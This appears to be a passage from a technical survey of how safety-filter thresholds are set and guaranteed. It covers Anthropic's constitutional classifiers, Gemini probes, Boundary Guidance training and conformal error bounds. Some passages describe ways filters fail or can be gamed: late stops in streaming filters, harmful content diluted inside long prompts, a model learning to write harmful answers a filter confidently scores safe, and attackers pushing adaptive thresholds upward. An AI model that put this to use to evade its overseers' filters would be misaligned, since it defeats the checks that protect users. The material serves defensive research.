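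Perfectly calibrated scores would limit false alarms, however long the answers were. Suppose each score were the true probability, given the text so far, that the finished answer will be harmful. At least half of the answers that reached 0.5 would then turn out to be harmful. If 0.1% of all answers are harmful, false alarms at that threshold could affect at most another 0.1%. But developers train filters on data with far more harmful answers than real traffic contains, so they can't rely on this limit.

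### Predicting the whole answer from its beginning

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, presents Anthropic's first system of this kind, which uses two fine-tuned language models. One scores the prompt, and the other scores the answer after each token, estimating the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.

The training labels also apply to complete answers. With y = 1 for a harmful answer, y = 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ for the prediction after token t, the loss is

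loss = λ × L − Σₜ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)],

where L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which acts as a regularizer, and λ is its weight.

The prediction pₜ can be either the current score or the highest score so far. For a harmless answer with scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the loss, leaving out L, is 1.24 using the current score. Using the highest score so far, the predictions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, and the loss rises to 1.94. The second option matches how the filter works, because the filter can't reverse a decision to stop. But it can make training unstable, because at each position only the highest-scoring token provides a training signal. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the current score and shift gradually to the highest score, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

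### Thresholds and refusals in the first system

The developers set the thresholds for the prompt and the answer together. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The false positive rate could exceed the unguarded chatbot's by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On single WildChat prompts, the rate itself could be at most 5%.

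On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, a prototype designed mainly to resist attacks refused about 44% of traffic, while an improved version covering the same kinds of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Another version, covering only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations from the site, or about 19 refusals. The training data, the underlying models and the rules about forbidden content also changed between versions, so new thresholds explain only part of the improvement.

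A streaming filter can also flag a harmful answer too late. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in the answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token where the score crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the text up to that point. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the user would already have seen harmful information. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but could make such late stops more common. During tests of the prototype, a fault in the software around the classifier also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after an answer had been flagged.

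### Smoothing the scores

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which evaluates an answer together with its prompt. This helps with answers that look harmless on their own, such as one that calls dangerous chemicals food flavourings at the user's request. The component that needs the least compute is a linear probe that uses the chatbot's own activations to produce a logit (a score before conversion to a probability) for each token.

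A single token can get a high logit by accident, so the developers average the logits over the last 16 tokens during training. If 15 of them have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −3.25, well below a threshold of 0. Averaging causes a short delay. If the logits rise from −4 to 8 and stay there, the average doesn't pass 0 until the sixth high token. The system in use replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which combines each new logit with the previous average and so needs only one stored number.

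Training on labels for complete answers causes another difficulty. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which goes on to explain how to make a weapon. The usual loss pushes the probability of harm during the opening towards 0.5. That is a correct forecast for these two answers, but it could make the filter stop both before anything harmful appears. Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to the positions with the highest smoothed logits z̄ₜ:

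loss = Σₜ wₜ × ℓₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ).

Here ℓₜ is the usual classification loss at position t, and τ, which controls how strongly the weights favour high logits, is 1. For smoothed logits of −4, −2 and 3, the weights are 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. If the answer is harmful, the loss is only 0.07, because the low scores at the beginning have very little weight. If the answer is harmless, the loss is 3.03, almost all of it from the last position. The probe can therefore give low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful answer with little penalty, while any confident false alarm on a harmless answer produces a large loss.

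After this training, a score reflects whether harm has already appeared more than how the answer will end. It is no longer a calibrated forecast, so developers have to set the threshold by counting errors on data. For their main comparisons, the developers set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They then tested the classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and the combination worked best. The full probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate classifier based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than that classifier did, so equal refusal rates on WildChat did not lead to equal rates on other kinds of text.

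### A cheap first stage

The final system runs the probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku-based classifier. The probe's threshold can be low because exceeding it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final logit is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −4, the combined score is −0.15, so with a final threshold of 0 the answer would continue. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why combining them works well. A filter needs this kind of new information when harmless texts are among those it scores highest. But the second stage can't catch an attack that the probe scores below the first threshold.

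Anthropic tried the system on a month of production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but that figure came from a different system. Their own comparison shows a smaller improvement. Paid testers attacked each system, and the table counts the high-risk vulnerabilities they found, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

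| System | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages without a probe | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Its main advantage was that it needed only about one fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. The evidence that it resists attacks better is encouraging but thin, because at the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

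All four refusal rates are below the 0.1% that the developers aimed for on WildChat. In contrast, the jailbreak detectors with thresholds set on Dolly's curated instructions flagged far more real messages than intended. WildChat consists of real conversations, which may be why the thresholds set on it transferred better.

### Pooling token scores in long prompts

Google's probes for Gemini score prompts rather than answers in progress, but they also have to turn many token scores into one decision. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues compare ways of doing this for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averages all the token scores. An attention probe computes a weighted average with learned weights. A MultiMax probe adds up the highest token score from each of several scoring heads. The researchers' preferred probe computes an attention-weighted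 average in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

Each probe had a single threshold, chosen to minimize a weighted average of its errors on validation data. False flags on ordinary requests had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. Lowering the threshold was therefore worthwhile only if it reduced the rate of missed attacks by more than ten percentage points for each point it added to the rate of false flags. The validation data contained only short prompts.

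The researchers then applied these thresholds to much longer prompts, which they made by adding large amounts of program code to harmless or harmful requests. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

| How the probe combines token scores | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
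| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax, on a probe trained with attention | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax throughout, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging token scores can miss an attack in a long prompt because the harmless code outweighs it. If 1,000 tokens of an attack score 10 and 899,000 tokens of code score −2, the average is −1.99. Taking the highest score can instead flag long prompts that are harmless. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains nine high scores on average. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too many long prompts, but in these results the attention probe flagged none of the harmless ones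 and missed most attacks.

Some of the false flags came from where the threshold was set. In an earlier analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favours a higher threshold. The MultiMax probe in the fourth row then flagged only 3.8% of long harmless prompts and missed 2.2% of long attacks. But it missed 24.1% of short attacks, so long prompts seem to need a higher threshold than short ones. The comparison isn't exact. The researchers trained 100 copies of each probe and kept the one with the lowest validation error, so the different weights may have led them to keep a different copy.

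An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, flagging 1.2% of long harmless prompts and missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The ten-token windows achieved similar results after training only on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage filter. Like the one in *CT0*, it sends only prompts with mid-range scores to a second model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike in Anthropic's system, a very high probe score is enough for a positive verdict. When the filter sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini, its weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

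### Training a model to avoid the threshold

All these systems adapt the filter to the model's answers. Developers can also adapt the answers to the filter. The obvious way is to train the chatbot to avoid being blocked, but this may produce answers that score just below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose Boundary Guidance, which rewards answers for scoring far from the threshold on either side:

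R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|.

Here u is a reward model's score for usefulness, t is the filter's probability that answer y to prompt x is unsafe, and the threshold is 0.5. An answer with t = 0.45 earns a bonus of 0.05, while answers with t = 0.05 and t = 0.95 both earn 0.45. The formula also rewards clearly harmful answers because the filter can easily block them.

The argument for this assumes that as the score rises, passing an answer becomes less valuable and blocking it becomes more valuable. If passing and blocking are equally good at the threshold, the system does worst on answers that score there, and moving answers away from the threshold in either direction can only help.

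Ball and Haupt trained four language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks and most of the rest ordinary instructions. The filter was Llama Guard 2, and answers could be at most 96 tokens long. Another language model, GPT-4.1, then judged what the user would see, with blocked answers counted as harmless but unhelpful. Helpfulness runs from 1 to 4, and a lower harmfulness score is better:

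| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model. Helpfulness rose by a statistically significant amount for the 0.5B model and Gemma, and the largest model's drop in helpfulness was not statistically significant. These comparisons are with the original models, so they don't show whether Boundary Guidance works better than training a model simply to avoid being blocked, the approach it was meant to improve on.

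Dropping u and rewarding only distance from the threshold worked about as well for the three larger models. The smallest model began to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. Refusals score far from the threshold, so they earn a high reward even though they are unhelpful.

The filter's mistakes create a more serious risk. A harmful answer that Llama Guard wrongly scores at 0.02 receives almost the full bonus, so a model could learn to write harmful answers that the filter confidently scores as safe. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this possibility. Their separate judge, GPT-4.1, provides some protection, because it would probably have scored many such answers as harmful, and its harmfulness scores fell. But each result comes from a single training run of one pass through the data, and longer training would give a model more opportunity to find the filter's weaknesses.

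One variant did raise harmfulness for three of the four models, from 0.14 to 0.27 for the largest, and it lowered helpfulness for all four. It rewarded high unsafe scores on prompts that a classifier labeled unsafe, which was meant to make blatantly harmful answers easier to block. The models refused less often and wrote more explicit answers, some of which the filter missed.

Ball and Haupt repeated the distance-only training of the 7B model with two weaker filters. Harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11 with ShieldGemma 2B and from 0.50 to 0.14 with a 125-million-parameter model, but helpfulness also fell, by 0.89 and 0.31 points respectively. They tested each trained model with the same filter used in its training, and leave for future work what happens when the operator later changes the filter. Such a test would help show whether a model has learned to write safer answers or only answers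 that one filter scores as safe. Boundary Guidance bases its reward on the score of the finished answer, so a filter that checks every token could still stop an answer whose final score would be low.

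## Thresholds set with a guaranteed error rate

Setting a threshold at the 95% quantile of the scores of a sample of harmless texts targets an FPR of 5% but doesn't guarantee it. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, provides a guarantee with almost the same procedure. The guarantee holds for any score, provided that future harmless texts resemble those used to set the threshold.

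### The conformal rule

Suppose an operator has n harmless texts that the classifier never saw in training and wants an FPR of at most a. The operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest, takes the score at rank

k = (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up,

and flags only texts that score above it. For n = 200 and a = 5%, the formula gives 190.95, so the threshold is the 191st lowest score.

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that a new harmless text is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 201 scores. The rule flags the new text only if at most nine of the other 200 score at least as high. In any set of 201 scores, at most ten can meet that condition, so the chance of a false flag is at most 10/201, or 4.98%. Ties can only lower this chance. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how accurate the classifier is.

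With too few harmless texts, k is larger than n and the rule flags nothing. A target error rate of 1% requires at least 99 harmless texts, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999.

*ConformalGuard*, which tests the rule on phishing emails, expresses it as a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of harmless examples scoring at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

Flagging every email with p ≤ a gives the same decisions as the rank rule. The p-value also lets an operator use several targets at once, though it is not the probability that an email is legitimate. The system in the paper passes emails with p above 0.10, automatically blocks those with p at or below 0.005, and sends the rest to analysts or specialists. On average, it therefore automatically blocks at most 0.5% of legitimate emails.

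The average includes variation in which 200 examples are drawn, but an operator usually draws only one sample. If no scores are tied, a threshold at the 191st score gives a realised FPR with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and the FPR exceeds 5% for about 45% of samples.

### Guarantees with a stated confidence

A higher rank protects against an unlucky sample. Suppose m of the n harmless texts score above the threshold. The chance of a sample that puts the realised FPR above a is then at most

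P(Bin(n, a) ≤ m),

the probability of m or fewer successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability a. For n = 200 and a = 5%, this is 45% for m = 9, 6.2% for m = 5 and 2.6% for m = 4. An operator who wants 95% confidence therefore uses the 196th score, which leaves four above it. The average FPR falls to 5/201, or 2.5%, so the extra confidence also costs some detection. Neyman-Pearson classification, which tries to catch as many harmful items as possible while keeping the FPR under a limit, uses this guarantee, and a method by Tong, Feng and Li chooses the rank in this way.

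The arithmetic is simplest when a test produces no false flags. Suppose an operator fixes a threshold beforehand and then tries it on 299 harmless texts. If its FPR were above 1%, the chance of seeing no false flags would be below 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. A clean result therefore supports the claim "FPR at most 1%" with 95% confidence. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the general formula for a clean test with an error limit a and a permitted failure probability δ:

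n = log δ / log(1 − a), rounded up.

A limit of 1% on the false positive rate requires 299 examples if none are falsely flagged, or 473 if one is. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 examples with no false flags.

Trying many candidates on the same examples weakens the evidence. If 20 classifiers all have an FPR just above 1%, each has almost a 5% chance of passing the test, so on average about one will pass. Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, treats each candidate as a separate hypothesis and corrects for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the number of examples needed for a clean test from 299 to 597.

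For thresholds on a single score, testing in a fixed order avoids this drawback. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it one step at a time, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can then be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Available Guardrails*, a study of how often limited data can support a guarantee.

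The order in which thresholds are tested and the rule for stopping both affect whether the error guarantee holds. Uddin and colleagues start from the most permissive threshold and continue past failures until one passes, which gives many unsafe thresholds a chance to pass by luck. Their proof treats this as a fixed-order test, but the proof for such tests doesn't cover a search that continues after a failure. They aimed to exceed the error limit in at most 10% of cases. In tests, they exceeded a 20% limit in 8 of 66 cases and a 10% limit in 7 of 34. They attribute the second result to small samples, but the search and noise in the test data could also have contributed.

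### Limits on other kinds of error

Conformal risk control, also by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends the average guarantee to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold moves in one direction. If a higher threshold reduces the loss, the operator chooses the lowest threshold for which

(total loss on n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a.

When the loss is 1 for a false flag and 0 otherwise, this is the same as the earlier conformal rule. With 200 harmless examples and a limit of 5%, it allows up to nine false flags among them.

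The added 1 is the worst possible loss, which the rule assumes for the next text. If the operator knew that text's real loss, they could choose a threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 texts at or below a. Because the texts are exchangeable, the next text's expected loss would then also be at or below a. Assuming the worst loss can only make the threshold stricter, so the expected loss under the real rule is no higher.

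To limit misses, the operator uses harmful examples and chooses the highest threshold that meets the same condition. With 100 examples and a limit of 10%, the filter may miss at most nine of them.

Losses can also reflect severity. Suppose a missed insult counts as 0.2, missed instructions for a weapon count as 1, and everything else counts as 0. With 999 messages and a limit of 0.01 on the average loss, the total loss can be at most 9, for example from 20 missed insults and five missed sets of weapon instructions. The formula doesn't work for precision, because raising a threshold can either raise or lower precision. Learn then Test can handle such measures because it tests each threshold separately.

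### Tests on harmful and toxic output

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) used these methods to set a fixed threshold for filters that check text as a model writes it. A false alarm at any step counts as one error for the whole answer or conversation, so the guarantee covers repeated checks.

Schirmer and colleagues set thresholds with both the average and the high-confidence guarantee, and tested them on two datasets of harmful output. FineHarm contains single answers, and a small model trained on the same dataset scored them token by token. The other dataset contains conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot, and Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits on both datasets. The true positive rate was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the conversations.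 They attribute this gap to the quality of the scores, although the two tests also used different kinds of data.

The comparison methods accumulate evidence over several steps and need a separate model for each step. One of them caught more of the harmful conversations, but the simple thresholds caught more on FineHarm and raised alarms earlier on both datasets. In a separate test on mathematical solutions, the researchers limited missed errors instead of false alarms. Misses stayed within the limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

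A limit on average harm can still allow a few very bad answers. If 95 of 100 answers have a toxicity of 0 and five have 0.8, the average is 0.04, but the average over the worst ten is 0.4. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, set a threshold that limits the average over the worst answers, known as conditional value at risk. Their system generates answers to a prompt until one has a machine toxicity score below the threshold, and the guarantee applies to the toxicity that people would perceive.

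The experiment used answers from Llama 2 7B to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 60% of the prompts for setting the threshold and 40% for testing. The goal was to keep average toxicity in the worst half, quarter or tenth of answers within a chosen limit, with 95% confidence. The limits ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, and all three versions of the method met them in the test. The guarantee for the version that needed the fewest extra answers becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows, while the guarantees for the other two hold for any sample size.

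Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, scored these answers in place of human raters. Versions of it retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. Higher correlations reduced the number of answers the system had to generate, but the limits held at every correlation tested.

### What ranking and calibration still decide

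A filter with a guaranteed FPR can still miss most harmful text. If a classifier gives every text a random score, the conformal rule still keeps its FPR at or below 5%, but its TPR will also be about 5%. The jailbreak detector MTK caught one of 500 SAA prompts on Llama 3 while its FPR was close to its target.

The phishing tests in *ConformalGuard* show how much the result depends on the scores. The researchers set the conformal threshold on 2,000 legitimate emails and compared it with an ordinary threshold from separate validation data. Both aimed for an FPR of 1% on 7,991 test emails:

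| Model | Distinct scores | FPR, ordinary | FPR, conformal | TPR, ordinary | TPR, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The validation data included 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance is very unlikely to explain the increase from a 1% rate to 4%. More likely, many emails had exactly the threshold score, and the ordinary method flagged all of them. The conformal rule leaves such tied emails unflagged, which keeps the FPR low but can miss many phishing emails, as it did with GPT-4o.

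With random sampling, a single GPT-4o run had a TPR of 28.5% at the conformal threshold. Averaging scores over three runs made them more varied and raised the TPR to 73.2%, while the FPR stayed near 0.5%.

Better calibration, in contrast, barely affects a rule that uses only ranks. Uddin and colleagues tested this on a task unrelated to harm, in which a classifier decides when a simple prediction model can replace an expensive one. They measured coverage, the share of cases they could safely give to the simple model. In one setting, beta calibration (a method related to Platt scaling) cut the ECE from 0.184 to 0.060, but coverage fell from 44.6% to 42.1%. Temperature scaling also lowered coverage by 2.5 points, and isotonic regression, which can create ties, lowered it by 4.8.

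A strictly increasing correction preserves the ranking of the scores, so it should leave coverage unchanged. Uddin and colleagues suggest that the original scores were too high for some borderline cases, but correcting these scores this way can't change their ranking, so another detail of the fitting probably contributed to the change in coverage. A perfect classifier would have reached a coverage of 74%. They attribute most of the gap between this figure and the classifier's actual coverage to poor ranking, since its AUROC was only 0.58.

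Ranking matters even more when labelled examples are scarce. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested several ways of deciding when to accept an image classifier's answer, with an error limit of 5%. The correction for multiple tests covered 315 combinations of method, threshold and sample size, so even a rule with no observed errors had to accept at least 171 examples to qualify for the guarantee. With 1,000 labelled images, the best-ranking score accepted 84.8% of test images, and a score that added a weaker signal accepted 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the score with the weaker signal met the guarantee.

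### When the traffic changes

The proof fails if new harmless texts differ from the threshold-setting data, as they did for the jailbreak detectors that moved from curated instructions to real users. *ConformalGuard* gives a limit on the damage to the average guarantee. If the two distributions of harmless texts have a total variation distance of ε, meaning that the probability of any type of text differs by at most ε between them, then

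FPR ≤ a + ε.

If 10% of an operator's harmless traffic comes from a new kind of user whose messages are unlike anything in the old data, ε could be 0.10. The guaranteed limit on the error rate then rises from 1% to 11%, which is too high to be useful.

A change in the base rate alone doesn't change the FPR, but it can break guarantees about precision or the overall error rate. Priye and colleagues measured this for a system that sorts user requests by intent and acts only when its confidence is high enough. They wanted at least 90% of accepted decisions to be right. When they raised the share of requests that fit no known intent to 30%, precision at the old thresholds fell to 75.3%.

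Giving each type of request its new weight in the threshold-setting data could repair this. With the exact weights, precision rose to 93.5%, but the system could act on only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated from unlabelled requests, it could act on 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

Reweighting can't help when the requests stay the same but the right decisions change. In moderation, this would happen if a platform changed its definition of harassment. Priye and colleagues simulated it by turning some of the system's confident correct decisions into errors. At a severity of 5%, resetting the thresholds with new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system could act on only about half of the requests. At 10%, no threshold met the target, so the system stopped acting.

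Monitoring may detect such a change too late. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that checked labels for 5% of the traffic. It detected a change with a severity of 2.5% within 2,000 labelled checks in only 11.3% of cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a standard alarm that goes off when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. With 1,000 original examples and 95% confidence, the simplest formula puts the upper bound 3.9 percentage points above the measured rate. An alarm with that margin would not go off if an FPR rose from 1% to 3%.

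### Users who adapt to the filter

A guarantee about misses fails when attackers choose their messages after seeing what the filter blocks, because the new attacks no longer resemble the harmful examples used to set the threshold. Even an attacker who learns nothing has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts against a filter that misses 10% of attacks. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better.

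Some methods adjust the threshold during use instead of assuming that traffic stays the same. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one called Conformal Decision Theory, which limits long-run risk without assumptions about the data. A simple rule of this kind updates the threshold t after each message:

new t = t + η(ℓ − a),

where ℓ is 1 if the system wrongly blocked the message and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. Adding up the updates over N messages gives

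average ℓ = a + (final t − initial t) / (ηN).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1, because a threshold above 1 blocks nothing. With η = 0.01 and 100,000 messages, the share of wrong blocks can therefore exceed a by at most about 0.1 percentage points, however users behave.

This rule needs a quick review of every blocked message, and it puts no limit on missed harm. An attacker could exploit it by sending many harmless messages that look dangerous. Each wrong block would raise the threshold, making it easier for a real attack to get through.

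### Guarantees for separate groups

A guarantee on the average error rate can also hold while one group of users has a much higher error rate. If 90% of harmless messages are in English with an FPR of 0.5% and the rest are in other languages with an FPR of 5.5%, the overall FPR is 1%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) describes the same problem in methods that limit false statements, where a single threshold can be too lenient for hard prompts and too strict for easy ones.

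The direct solution is to set a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs its own examples. For 95% confidence that 50 groups all have an FPR of at most 1%, the Bonferroni correction requires 688 harmless examples from each group, none of them flagged.

Priye and colleagues calculated how many accepted examples are needed to guarantee 90% precision. With a true error rate of 5%, a single group needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of obtaining the guarantee, while 50 groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. The number needed depends far more on how close the true error rate is to the 10% limit than on the number of groups. At a 9% error rate, each of the 50 groups would need 13,407.

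Priye and colleagues also tested a moderation classifier on Civil Comments, a collection of public comments. With a precision target of 90%, the system could act on 97% of comments using one threshold for all of them, and on 85% with a separate guarantee for each of five groups. Merging small groups makes guarantees easier to obtain, but they advise against it when the law or fairness requires separate treatment, because a high error rate in one part of a merged group can again go unnoticed.
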